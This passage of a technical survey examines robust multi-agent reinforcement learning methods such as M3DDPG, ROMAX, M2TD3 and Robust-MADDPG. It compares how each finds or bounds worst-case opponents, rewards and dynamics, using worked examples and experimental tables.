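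If a poor choice of α were to blame, the minimax objective would not be at fault, but this does not help someone training agents for a new task. Tuning α for robustness requires test opponents that resemble the ones the agents will later meet, and engineers usually use M3DDPG because they do not know what those opponents will do. If they instead tune α on nominal performance, they will tend to favour small values, which give the least protection.

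## Can the worst case be found better than with one gradient step?

Sun and colleagues argue that M3DDPG's gradient step can miss the worst case even when α suits the task, because it finds only one set of harmful actions and worse ones may exist nearby. Their method, ROMAX (robust multi-agent reinforcement learning via convex relaxation), replaces the step with a calculation that may overestimate how bad the critic's worst case is but never underestimates it. Later methods search from several starting points, train a separate network to find harmful changes, or make the adversary partly random.

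### Upper and lower bounds

Let B be the set of actions the other agents may take, such as all actions within a distance ε of their current ones. The agent's worst case is the lowest value of Q over B. If the gradient step leads to some actions $\hat{a}_{-i}$ in B, the critic's value there cannot be lower than that:

$$Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, \hat{a}_{-i}) \;\ge\; \min_{a_{-i} \in B} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i})$$

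M3DDPG therefore maximizes an upper bound on the worst-case value, and a high upper bound does not guarantee a high worst-case value. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, and the critic's estimates after the gradient step are 3 for the first and 2 for the second. If the true worst-case values are 1 and 2, training favours the first action even though its worst case is lower.

More gradient steps would usually bring the estimate closer to the minimum, but it would still be an upper bound. Like Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues reject extra steps because they take too much computation. Sun and colleagues look for a lower bound instead. If training raises the lower bound to 1.5, the critic's true minimum must be at least 1.5.

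### How ROMAX computes a lower bound

The critic is a network of ReLUs (rectified linear units), each of which outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The bend at zero is what makes the minimum hard to find, since everything else in the network is linear. ROMAX first works out a range for each unit's input, from l to u, given that the other agents' actions stay in B. If the range includes zero, ROMAX replaces the exact rule x = max(0, z) with three linear inequalities:

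$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

Together they allow every point in a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU, and its upper side is the straight line between the ReLU's values at l and u. If the range from l to u does not include zero, the unit is already linear and needs no replacement.

ROMAX then minimizes the critic's output over all actions in B and all unit outputs that the inequalities allow. This is a linear program, like the one minimax-Q solves, if B is also defined by linear constraints, such as bounds on each component of an action. The inequalities always allow the network's actual unit outputs, so the program's minimum, written $\underline{Q}_i$ here, cannot be higher than the true minimum.

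The actor does not train on this bound alone. It maximizes a mixture of the bound and the ordinary Q value:

$$\max_{\theta_i}\; \Big[(1 - \kappa_i)\, Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i}) + \kappa_i\, \underline{Q}_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i)\Big], \qquad a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$$

The critic's target contains the same mixture for the next step:

$$y = r_i + \gamma\Big[(1 - \kappa_i)\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_i', a_{-i}') + \kappa_i\, \underline{Q}_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_i')\Big]$$

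The weight κ lies between 0 and 1, and a weight of 0 gives MADDPG. Sun and colleagues mix the two because the bound may be far below the true minimum early in training, which could make learning unstable.

ROMAX also fixes part of M3DDPG's stale replay problem. It centres the set B on the actions that the other agents' current policies would choose, so the worst case no longer depends on old replayed actions. The ordinary Q term in the actor's update still uses replayed actions.

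### Two small examples

Suppose an opponent's action a can range from −0.5 to 0.5 and is currently 0, and the critic has learned

$$Q(a) = -\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a)$$

This equals −|a|, so any move by the opponent hurts the agent, and the true minimum is −0.5 at either end. At a = 0 the gradients of the two units cancel, so the gradient step leaves a unchanged and M3DDPG would use 0 as the worst-case value.

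In the relaxation, the first unit's output is at most 0.5a + 0.25 and the second's is at most −0.5a + 0.25. Their sum is therefore at most 0.5 for every a, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 on Q. This equals the critic's true minimum, and ROMAX needs only that value. The relaxation can't be used to identify the harmful action, because its minimum is −0.5 at every a, including a = 0, where the real critic gives 0.

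Now suppose the critic contains two identical units that cancel:

$$Q(a) = \text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(a)$$

Q is 0 everywhere, so the opponent can do no harm. But the relaxation treats the two outputs as separate variables. At a = 0 it allows the first to be 0 while the second is 0.25, which gives a bound of −0.25. An agent that trains on this bound prepares for harm that cannot happen. The error is smaller when the set of actions is smaller. If a can range only from −0.1 to 0.1, the bound is −0.05.

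A trained critic has many units whose effects partly cancel, and errors in the lower bound can build up from layer to layer. These errors may also be larger for some of the agent's actions than for others. Raising the bound therefore does not necessarily maximize the original worst-case objective, although Sun and colleagues write that it is guaranteed to. Suppose one action has a true minimum of 2 and a bound of 0, while another has a true minimum of 1 and a bound of 0.5. Training on the bound favours the second action, which does guarantee at least 0.5 but has a worse true minimum than the first.

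The released settings point to an even looser bound than the linear program gives. To save time, Sun and colleagues used a software library that combines two faster methods:

$$\underline{Q}_i = \beta\, \underline{Q}_i^{\text{IBP}} + (1 - \beta)\, \underline{Q}_i^{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes interval bound propagation (IBP) as replacing each input with a range and calculating, layer by layer, the range of possible outputs. IBP ignores any connection between units. CROWN-IBP keeps some of these connections by using linear bounds. Both methods give valid lower bounds, so a mixture of the two bounds is also valid.

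| Estimate of the minimum | −ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) | ReLU(a) − ReLU(a) |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | −0.5 | 0 |
| One gradient step from a = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear program | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Interval bound propagation | −1 | −0.5 |

Sun and colleagues list a minimum of 0.9 for β, so at least 90% of the weight falls on the interval bound. In the first example, the mixture would then be at most −0.95, almost twice as bad as the true worst case.

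### What the certificate covers

Sun and colleagues call the lower bound a robustness certificate. It guarantees only that, for the current critic and the agent's chosen action, no actions in B can bring the critic's estimate below the bound.

The critic may be wrong, particularly about actions that the other agents have seldom tried, so a bound on its estimate may not hold for the return the agent actually gets. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between methods that certify Q values and methods that certify the cumulative reward itself. CARRL, a single-agent method that certifies Q values, uses its bounds to choose the action with the highest guaranteed Q value. ROMAX uses its bounds only during training, to update the actor and the critic. Each bound becomes outdated when the networks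 change, and the critic is discarded after training.

The mixture also weakens the guarantee. With κ = 0.5, an action with an ordinary value of 1 and a bound of −1 scores 0, while an action with an ordinary value of 0.2 and a bound of −0.4 scores −0.1. Training therefore pushes the policy toward the first action, although its guaranteed value is lower. Sun and colleagues do not state which κ they used.

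The certificate also does not apply to opponents outside B. The worst case in ROMAX, which Sun and colleagues describe as approximately global, is global only within B. They list a maximum radius of 0.1, though they hope that ROMAX will prepare agents for opponents with drastically different behaviour. In the earlier hunting game, for example, a predator learns to guard only if training shifts its partner by more than 4/9. The payoffs are linear, so a gradient step already finds the exact minimum. With a radius of 0.1, a better search would change nothing, because the predator is unprepared only because B is too small.

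ROMAX has no step size α, and Sun and colleagues present this as its main advantage over M3DDPG. However, the user has to choose ε, κ and β instead.

### ROMAX in cross-play

Sun and colleagues trained MADDPG, M3DDPG and ROMAX with five random seeds each on predator-prey and physical deception. They then paired every adversary with every opposing team and played ten episodes for each of the 25 seed combinations. The table gives the average reward per step with its standard error. In predator-prey, the adversaries are the three predators and the opposing team is a single prey.

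| Adversary | Opposing side | Predators | Prey | Deception adversary | Deception team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | −0.017 ± 0.012 | −0.550 ± 0.017 | −0.795 ± 0.017 | 0.482 ± 0.005 |
| MADDPG | M3DDPG | 0.160 ± 0.045 | −0.502 ± 0.053 | −0.689 ± 0.031 | 0.248 ± 0.020 |
| MADDPG | ROMAX | 0.031 ± 0.020 | −0.406 ± 0.025 | −0.814 ± 0.032 | 0.338 ± 0.020 |
| M3DDPG | MADDPG | 0.307 ± 0.043 | −0.718 ± 0.051 | −0.742 ± 0.029 | 0.225 ± 0.021 |
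| M3DDPG | M3DDPG | 0.250 ± 0.048 | −0.609 ± 0.060 | −0.819 ± 0.018 | 0.467 ± 0.004 |
| M3DDPG | ROMAX | −0.043 ± 0.031 | −0.290 ± 0.042 | −0.839 ± 0.037 | 0.271 ± 0.020 |
| ROMAX | MADDPG | 0.560 ± 0.032 | −1.093 ± 0.037 | −0.572 ± 0.028 | 0.128 ± 0.019 |
| ROMAX | M3DDPG | 0.428 ± 0.055 | −0.936 ± 0.057 | −0.613 ± 0.033 | 0.133 ± 0.019 |
| ROMAX | ROMAX | 0.132 ± 0.020 | −0.477 ± 0.026 | −0.512 ± 0.010 | 0.283 ± 0.003 |

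ROMAX adversaries earned the highest rewards against every opposing side in both tasks. ROMAX prey also did best against all three kinds of predator. Summed over both roles and all pairings, ROMAX scored −0.053 in predator-prey and −0.805 in physical deception, while MADDPG and M3DDPG each scored below −1.4 in both tasks.

Cross-play mixes general skill with robustness, but these tables show more detail than the 2019 bars. When ROMAX predators replaced MADDPG predators, MADDPG prey lost 0.543 per step, M3DDPG prey lost 0.434 and ROMAX prey lost 0.071. ROMAX prey may have lost less partly because they had trained against ROMAX predators. It is fairer to compare two methods against an adversary that neither trained with, and ROMAX won all four such comparisons involving its prey or teams. Two of the wins were clear. ROMAX prey scored −0.290 against M3DDPG predators, compared with −0.718 for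 MADDPG prey, and ROMAX teams scored 0.338 against MADDPG adversaries in physical deception, compared with 0.248 for M3DDPG teams. The margins in the other two were only about 1.6 standard errors.

The physical deception results show the trade-off that a minimax objective should produce. ROMAX teams earned between 0.271 and 0.338 against the three adversaries, while MADDPG teams earned between 0.128 and 0.482. ROMAX had the lowest best result of the three methods, but its worst result was about twice as high as the worst result of either other method. The teams' totals do not show this trade-off (0.892 ± 0.033 for ROMAX, 0.848 ± 0.139 for M3DDPG and 0.835 ± 0.150 for MADDPG), because MADDPG and M3DDPG teams did so well against adversaries from their own method.

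In the attack test, new predators learned to exploit frozen prey. ROMAX prey kept the highest return, while MADDPG and M3DDPG prey did as well as each other.

ROMAX did better than M3DDPG in the same experiments, but these results do not show that the lower bound was responsible. ROMAX also differs from M3DDPG in its mixture with ordinary Q values and in the starting point of its search. Sun and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, and they suspect that they chose α badly for their M3DDPG agents. Testing a version of ROMAX with a gradient step in place of the bound would have shown how much the bound contributes.

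An iteration of ROMAX took 1.08 times as long as one of MADDPG. That figure is for the fast, loose bounds, and *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* later measured a much larger overhead. The paper also tested ROMAX in StarCraft battles where a trained attacker took over one teammate. ROMAX and M3DDPG teams were both less robust than teams trained with the paper's own method, which uses no adversary. The paper attributes this to ROMAX and M3DDPG assuming that all the other agents are adversaries, which a tighter bound would not change.

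### Several candidates and learned adversaries

A gradient search is less likely to miss the worst case if it starts from several places. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to train single robots. Its adversary sets properties of the simulation, such as the mass of a pole, rather than other agents' actions. The critic takes these properties as input, much as MADDPG's critic takes the other agents' actions.

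Their algorithm, M2TD3, keeps N candidates for the worst setting. At each update, the actor improves against whichever candidate currently gives the lowest value, and only that candidate moves a little further in the harmful direction. If a candidate comes too close to another, or is seldom the worst, the algorithm replaces it with a random one. M3DDPG discards each harmful shift after one update, whereas M2TD3's candidates can move far over many updates. In the first ReLU example, a candidate that started anywhere except 0 would reach −0.5 or 0.5.

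Tanabe and colleagues varied the number of candidates, N, on a task in which a cart balances a pole of unknown mass. They measured worst-case performance as the lowest average reward over a grid of masses. The score was 577 ± 129 with one candidate, 822 ± 113 with five and 907 ± 89 with ten. Replacing seldom-used candidates seemed important, because the score with five candidates fell to 541 ± 145 without it. Replacing candidates that were too close together did not help. The standard errors are large, so only the gap between one candidate and ten is reasonably clear.

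Tanabe and colleagues also adapted M3DDPG to their setting, treating the simulation's properties as the opponent. A version of M2TD3 built on DDPG, which M3DDPG also uses, had a higher worst-case score than M3DDPG in 17 of 19 tasks. They attribute this to M3DDPG's adversary being too strong, because M3DDPG assumes a new worst case at every time step, while a property such as a pole's mass stays the same throughout an episode. The same reasoning might apply to an opponent whose habits are unfamiliar but consistent. The two algorithms also search for the worst case differently, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a better search from that of a more realistic adversary.

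No search method has performed best on every task. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports that a later method's worst-case score was about six times M2TD3's on a hopping robot with two unknown properties (32.68 against 5.33), but lower than M2TD3's on a four-legged robot (0.90 against 4.13).

Another option is to train a second network to find the worst case. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) gives the adversary its own actor, trained alongside the agent's. Two critics take the state, the agent's action and the disturbance as inputs, and the two actors follow the critics' gradients in opposite directions. Once trained, the adversary's actor produces a disturbance directly from the state, and it can learn to choose disturbances far from zero. The method was designed to control a single quadrotor. With several agents,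 the adversary's network would also have to adapt to all of their changing policies.

### Softer adversaries

Finding the exact worst case does not necessarily improve training. In the earlier M3DDPG example, an agent facing a large enough perturbation learned to do nothing. Several methods therefore deliberately weaken the adversary, at least at first.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) makes the adversary partly random. Its adversary tries to lower the agent's return but also gains from entropy, that is, from spreading probability over many actions. For a single choice from a list, the best policy for such an adversary is

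$$P(a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp\big(-Q(a_i, a_{-i})/\eta\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(-Q(a_i, b)/\eta\big)}$$

where the temperature η sets the weight on entropy. Suppose the adversary has two actions, which leave the agent with 0 or 1. At a temperature of 10 it picks the harmful one 52% of the time, at 1 it does so 73% of the time and at 0.2 more than 99%. The algorithm, QARL, starts with a high temperature and lowers it until the adversary is fully rational. The agent thus learns the task against mild opposition before it meets the worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise makes training progressively harder. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy first and the other responds, which matches the situation of a frozen agent facing an attacker. Its agents were more robust than the baselines in a single-agent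 task and a multi-agent one.

Tanabe and colleagues also tried a "soft" version of M2TD3, intended to improve average performance while still considering the worst case. Its average score was higher than M2TD3's in only 9 of the 19 tasks, and its worst-case score was also higher in 9 of the 19.

Randomness can also keep agents from overfitting to the adversary. A deterministic adversary always produces the same attack in the same situation, so agents can learn to counter only that attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for teams that receive false observations. Its adversary trains alongside the team and has two parts. A "director" chooses target actions for the agents, and learns to lower the team's expected reward while keeping its choices as random as possible. A "generator" then creates false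 observations intended to make the agents take those actions. An additional loss measures how far the agents' altered behaviour is from the director's targets.

The division of labour lets the director look for harmful behaviour without working out how to cause it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum and that this leads to the optimal adversary. The proof covers an adversary whose objective includes randomness as well as harm, and it does not guarantee that the trained team will withstand other attacks. In StarCraft battles and simulated driving, their teams were more robust than those of earlier methods against several kinds of false observation, and still performed very well without any. The experiments do not test opponents who change their actions, which is the problem M3DDPG addresses.

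An adversary can also be selective about when it attacks. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two players to the game, an adversary and a switcher that chooses which agent malfunctions and when. The switcher concentrates on the states where a failure would matter most, whereas M3DDPG perturbs every other agent at every step.

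### Adversaries with other aims

All of these adversaries try to lower the agents' value or reward, and those that rely on a critic are affected by its errors. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) noticed this in StarCraft, where attacks meant to minimize value often made units move back and forth with little purpose. The critic's estimates were unreliable for actions the agents would not normally take.

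Their own adversary tries to stop teammates from influencing one another. In each episode, it randomly divides the team into two groups of varying size and hides the parts of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group. With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with those least connected to what the larger group is doing. This probability rises with the team's success rate, so here too the training gradually gets harder.

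Lee and colleagues compared this with adding random noise to the same parts of the observations and with shifting them along the gradient, as in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested the trained teams in battles with one randomly chosen ally disabled. In a battle with eight marines, teams trained with hidden information won 88.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% for random noise and 38.5% for gradient shifts. In a second battle with mixed units, the figures were 88.7%, 71.9% and 77.6%. The most harmful direction according to a critic therefore need not be the most useful one to train on. However, a disabled ally is a different disturbance from a shifted observation, so these results do not show which team would best resist a gradient attack.

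The strength of the adversary still needed tuning. Robustness generally improved at first as Lee and colleagues allowed larger groups of agents to be cut off, but groups that were too large made it hard to learn a robust policy. In one battle, robustness was best when at most one agent was cut off.

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* addresses the case where the team cannot know an attacker's objective. It models a continuous range of attackers with different objectives and groups their policies into a finite number of types by how a reference team performs against them. The team then looks for a policy that responds well given its uncertainty about which type it faces, instead of preparing for a single worst case.

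## What if the rewards or the dynamics differ from training?

M3DDPG prepares agents for changes in other agents' behavior, but it assumes the simulator's rewards and transition function T are correct. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. They were motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies that work in simulation often do badly in the real world. They model the problem as a robust Markov game, an idea from operations research in which agents know the rewards and dynamics only approximately.

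### A nature player for each agent

The designers of a robust Markov game specify, for every state, a set of possible rewards and a set of possible transition probabilities. An imaginary player called nature then picks whatever in these uncertainty sets is worst for the agent. The value of a state to agent i satisfies

$$V_i(s) = \max_{\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)}\; \min_{\bar r_i \in \mathcal{R}_i(s),\; \bar T \in \mathcal{T}(s)}\; \sum_{a} \Big(\prod_{j} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)\Big[\bar r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar T(s' \mid s, a)\, V_i(s')\Big]$$

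where a stands for the actions of all the agents. M3DDPG's objective takes its minimum over the other agents' actions. Here the other agents follow their policies, and the minimum is over rewards and dynamics.

Nature chooses the worst case for each agent separately, so these worst cases may be incompatible. In a predator-prey game, for example, each side may prepare for terrain that favours the other.

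In a robust Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy attains the maximum in this equation given the others' policies, so no agent can raise its worst-case value by changing its policy alone. Zhang and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets are compact, which roughly means bounded and including their boundaries. The particle world has continuous positions, so the theorem does not cover it.

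The shape of the uncertainty set matters as much as its size. In the earlier hunting game, two predators earn 10 each if both surround the prey, and a predator that guards while its partner surrounds earns 6. Suppose the designers trust every payoff except the 10, which could be as low as 4. Nature picks 4, which is less than the 6 for guarding beside a surrounding partner, so both predators guard. Suppose instead that every payoff could be off by up to 3. Nature lowers them all by 3, so joint surrounding earns 7 and guarding beside a surrounding partner earns 3. The payoff differences between actions stay the same, and so do the equilibria. Reward uncertainty that is equal for every payoff therefore gives agents no reason to change their behaviour.

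### Why convergence needs strong conditions

Zhang and colleagues first propose a form of Q-learning. After every transition, it computes an equilibrium of the game that the current Q values define and uses the value of that equilibrium in the next update.

Single-agent Q-learning converges because its update rule shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. This argument can fail in general-sum games, where one agent's gain need not be another's loss. Such games may have several equilibria with different values. In the hunting game, both predators surround and earn 10 in one equilibrium, and both guard and earn 5 in another. Two nearly identical sets of estimates can lead to values of 10 and 5, depending on which equilibrium the algorithm selects.

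The convergence proof, which covers two agents, rules this out by assumption. At every iteration, the equilibrium must either give each agent its highest payoff in the game or be one where each agent gains if the other deviates. Both equilibria of the hunting game qualify, so the proof also assumes that the algorithm keeps selecting the same kind. Learning must also visit every state and action infinitely often. Nobody can check in advance which games the estimates will produce during learning, and Zhang and colleagues present the result only as a proof of concept.

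Adding nature also makes simple games harder to solve. Minimax-Q can solve an ordinary two-player zero-sum game with a linear program, but giving each player a separate nature player turns it into a general-sum game. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) cites a proof that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two-player zero-sum games with uncertain rewards. There is no known efficient algorithm for PPAD-hard problems.

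### Robust-MADDPG

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues built Robust-MADDPG, which adds a nature network $\nu_i$ to each agent's actor and critic. The network takes the state and all the agents' actions and outputs a reward. The critic's target uses this output in place of the recorded reward:

$$y = \nu_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N) + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N')$$

The actor's update is the same as in MADDPG. The nature network learns to output low rewards, with a penalty for straying from the rewards $\bar r_i$ that the agent received. In effect it minimizes

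$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_i + \eta\,(\nu_i - \bar r_i)^2\big]$$

The weight η replaces an explicit uncertainty set. Values of 0.001 or 0.01 were too small to keep the outputs realistic, and values between 0.1 and 1 generally worked, though the best value depended on the task.

For each combination of state and actions, the output that optimizes this objective is the average reward received there minus 1/(2η). The subtracted amount is the same everywhere, so, as in the hunting game, it doesn't affect which actions are best. A nature network that learned its task perfectly would therefore make the agents no more cautious. It would only give the critic rewards with the random noise averaged out.

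Zhang and colleagues also derive the gradient for a nature player that alters the transition probabilities, but their experiments cover reward uncertainty only.

### Experiments with noisy rewards

The experiments used four particle-world tasks and added random, rather than worst-case, noise to the rewards during training. The noisy rewards followed a truncated normal distribution centred on the true reward. A parameter λ set the strength of the noise, which was the same for all actions. The experiments measure how well agents learn from noisy rewards, not how they cope with a change after training.

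In cooperative navigation, MADDPG, M3DDPG and Robust-MADDPG all reached a success rate of almost 100% without noise. With strong noise, MADDPG and M3DDPG had difficulty learning to cover the landmarks, while Robust-MADDPG reached much higher success rates.

The keep-away results are less favourable. The table gives the average number of steps per episode that the agent spent at the target against a MADDPG adversary, with 95% confidence intervals.

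| Noise λ | MADDPG agent | M3DDPG agent | Robust-MADDPG agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.76 ± 1.48 | 16.67 ± 1.49 | 5.05 ± 2.56 |
| 1 | 6.23 ± 2.77 | 9.61 ± 2.95 | 10.15 ± 3.06 |
| 2 | 3.75 ± 2.29 | 4.19 ± 2.24 | 7.21 ± 2.78 |
| 3 | 1.37 ± 1.41 | 1.47 ± 1.51 | 5.35 ± 2.64 |

Robust-MADDPG did best at the two highest noise levels, but without noise its agent spent less than a third as long at the target as the other methods' agents. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this result. A nature network that fitted the rewards badly is a more likely cause than the usual effect of caution, because the method did twice as well once some noise was present.

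M3DDPG did about as badly as MADDPG under strong noise. This is unsurprising, because it learns from the recorded rewards just as MADDPG does.

Only Robust-MADDPG and MADDPG were compared on the other two tasks. In physical deception with λ = 3, Robust-MADDPG teams reached the target in 72% of episodes against a MADDPG adversary, compared with 61% for MADDPG teams. With λ = 2 the gap was larger (86% versus 68%), but the adversary also reached the target more often against the Robust-MADDPG team (66% versus 54%). In predator-prey, Robust-MADDPG predators caught MADDPG prey more often than MADDPG predators did, both with strong noise (4.64 versus 3.20 catches per episode) and with none (3.40 versus 2.31).

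The gains under noise may come from averaging the rewards rather than from preparing for bad ones. Zhang and colleagues did not include a version whose extra network predicts the reward without trying to lower it, which could have shown which explanation is right.

### Can perturbed opponents stand in for changed dynamics?

Li and colleagues note that, from one agent's perspective, perturbing the opponents' actions is a special kind of adversarial noise on the dynamics. That is correct, but such noise covers only effects that the other agents' actions can produce. With perturbation sizes $\alpha_j$, the dynamics that M3DDPG can present to agent i are

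$$\big\{\, T(\cdot \mid s, a_i, a_{-i} + \varepsilon) \;:\; \lVert \varepsilon_j \rVert \le \alpha_j \text{ for all } j \ne i \,\big\}$$

Some physical changes fall within this set. If a prey's acceleration equals its force divided by its mass, a prey that is 20% lighter accelerates 1.25 times as fast, as if the original prey had pushed 25% harder. When the prey's action has length 1, a shift of 0.25 in the same direction has the same effect. The largest α that Li and colleagues tried was 0.1, which corresponds to a prey about 9% lighter. Wind that pushes on the opponents also acts like a shift in their actions.

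M3DDPG's perturbations don't cover changes to the agent's own body or footing, because they leave the agent's own action $a_i$ unchanged. Shifting actions also can't represent a moved obstacle. Guo and colleagues' version of M3DDPG covers some of these cases because it also shifts the agent's own next action in the critic's target.

The connection between actions and dynamics is more exact for a single agent. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, consider an adversary that takes over a robot's controls with probability α at each step. They prove that preparing for this adversary is equivalent to preparing for the worst dynamics (and matching rewards) in the set

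$$\mathcal{P}_\alpha = \big\{(1-\alpha)\,P + \alpha\, P^{\bar\pi}\big\}$$

where P is the normal dynamics and $P^{\bar\pi}$ is what happens when some policy $\bar\pi$ is in control. An engineer who sets α therefore also chooses a set of dynamics, without having to describe it. But the set contains only changes that the robot's own motors could cause, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot handle every kind of worst case.

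In a second version, the adversary adds a bounded amount to every action, which is closer to what M3DDPG does. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots both ways and tested them with body masses not used in training. Both versions beat ordinary DDPG in most tasks, even without any disturbance. But the takeover version did worse than DDPG at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for that task.

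They also tried using the adversary only in the learning updates, as M3DDPG does, and not in the environment. This preserved most of the benefit when the adversary added perturbations to the robots' actions. When the adversary took over the actions instead, it had to act in the environment too to give the benefit. So keeping perturbations out of the environment does not necessarily weaken M3DDPG, though these robots had no opponents and the adversary changed their own actions.

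*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) points out that reward perturbations are a special case of changed dynamics, because the reward can be made part of the state. A method that covers all changes in the dynamics therefore also covers changes in the rewards, but a method that perturbs opponents' actions does not fully cover either.

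### M3DDPG with changed masses and friction

Tanabe and colleagues' robot experiments do not directly test this claim. M3DDPG had a lower worst-case score than M2-DDPG, the DDPG version of M2TD3, in 17 of 19 tasks. But the imagined opponent chose the masses and friction directly, so M3DDPG had the right uncertainty set from the start, and the comparison is about how well it trains against that set.

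The gap varied greatly by task. For a running robot on a floor of unknown friction, the worst-case scores were 2,240 for M2-DDPG and −130 for M3DDPG. In three tasks where a humanoid had to stand up, the two methods were about equal.

M3DDPG had a higher worst-case score than TD3 in only 9 of the 19 tasks, even though TD3 was trained with one fixed set of masses and friction and no defence against changes in them. This is partly because M3DDPG builds on DDPG, the less stable predecessor of TD3, which Tanabe and colleagues kept because they found it difficult to replace with TD3. Still, minimax training did not reliably make up for the weaker learner.

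M3DDPG did much better when an adversary pushed the robots, as in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Tanabe and colleagues trained five policies per method, then trained three new attackers against each frozen policy. They recorded the lowest score any attacker reached at any point in its training, which is a stricter test than using one attacker.

| Task | M3DDPG, no attack | M3DDPG, worst case | M2-DDPG, worst case | TD3, worst case |
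|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 12,100 | 11,300 | 11,300 | 10,200 |
| Hopper | 1,660 | 690 | 2,160 | 500 |
| Pole balancing | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 30 |
| Swimmer | 151 | 121 | 119 | 96 |
| Walker | 2,260 | 1,630 | 1,750 | 3,740 |

Here M3DDPG performed about as well as M2-DDPG in four tasks and clearly worse only on the hopper. It also had a higher worst-case score than TD3 in every task except the walker, where its score was low even without an attack.

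The contrast supports Tanabe and colleagues' view that M3DDPG is too pessimistic about fixed properties such as mass, since its assumptions suit an attacker that can push in a new direction each moment. However, M2-DDPG was also at a disadvantage in this test because it trained one adversary instead of keeping several candidates for the worst case. The results suggest using M3DDPG's objective for disturbances that change from moment to moment, and a method like M2TD3 for properties that stay fixed throughout an episode.

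### Guarantees for distributionally robust Markov games

Recent theory has focused on distributionally robust Markov games, which consider the worst case over all transition probabilities within a fixed distance of the simulator's, usually measured by total variation. With a radius ρ of 0.1, up to 10% of the probability can move from the best next states to the worst one. The agents may never be able to reach that state in the simulator, in which case perturbing their actions cannot reproduce the change.

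Most of this work looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, because Nash equilibria are hard to compute. A mediator draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each agent its part of that action. The equilibrium is robust if no agent can improve its worst-case return by ignoring the recommendations altogether.

Researchers have mainly studied how many simulated transitions an algorithm needs to find such an equilibrium. The table follows Wang's comparison of upper bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode, ε the permitted error and $A_i$ the number of actions available to agent i. $A_*$ is the largest $A_i$, and D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ.

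| What nature may do | Samples sufficient |
|---|---|
| Change the dynamics of each joint action, earlier bound | $S H^3 D \prod_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ |
| Change the dynamics of each joint action, Wang's bound | $S A_* H^5 D^4 / \varepsilon^4$ |
| Change the dynamics averaged over the other agents' actions | $S H^6 D \sum_i A_i / \varepsilon^4$ |
| Send the agents to the worst state with a fixed probability | $S H^3 D \sum_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ |

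The product in the top row grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Before 2026, researchers avoided this growth mainly by changing what nature may do. For example, *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) obtained the bound in the bottom row for a nature player that, with a fixed probability, sends the agents to the worst state. Others kept the original problem but allowed only tiny uncertainty sets. According to *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), a 2023 method requires a radius no larger than the greater of ε/(SH²) and p/H, where p is the smallest positive transition probability. With 100 states, 20 steps, ε = 1 and p = 0.01, the limit is 0.0005.

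In November 2026 Wang removed the exponential growth without either restriction. This is difficult because taking the worst case before averaging over the other agents' choices gives a different value from averaging first. Suppose the other agents choose at random, with equal probability, between leading to a state worth 0 and leading to a state worth 1, and nature can move half of the probability. The worst-case values of the two choices are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. But if the algorithm averages the dynamics first, each state has probability one half, so nature can move all of the good state's probability to the bad state, and the value is 0. Algorithms for ordinary Markov games can learn from one sampled transition at a time, but doing that here gives a biased answer.

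Wang's algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state, the agents repeatedly play against one another with random strategies, and the simulator returns a batch of next states for their joint action. Each agent estimates its worst case from this shared batch and shifts its strategy towards actions that did well. The bias shrinks with the square root of the batch size and does not depend on the number of states, so the algorithm doesn't need to learn the dynamics of every joint action.

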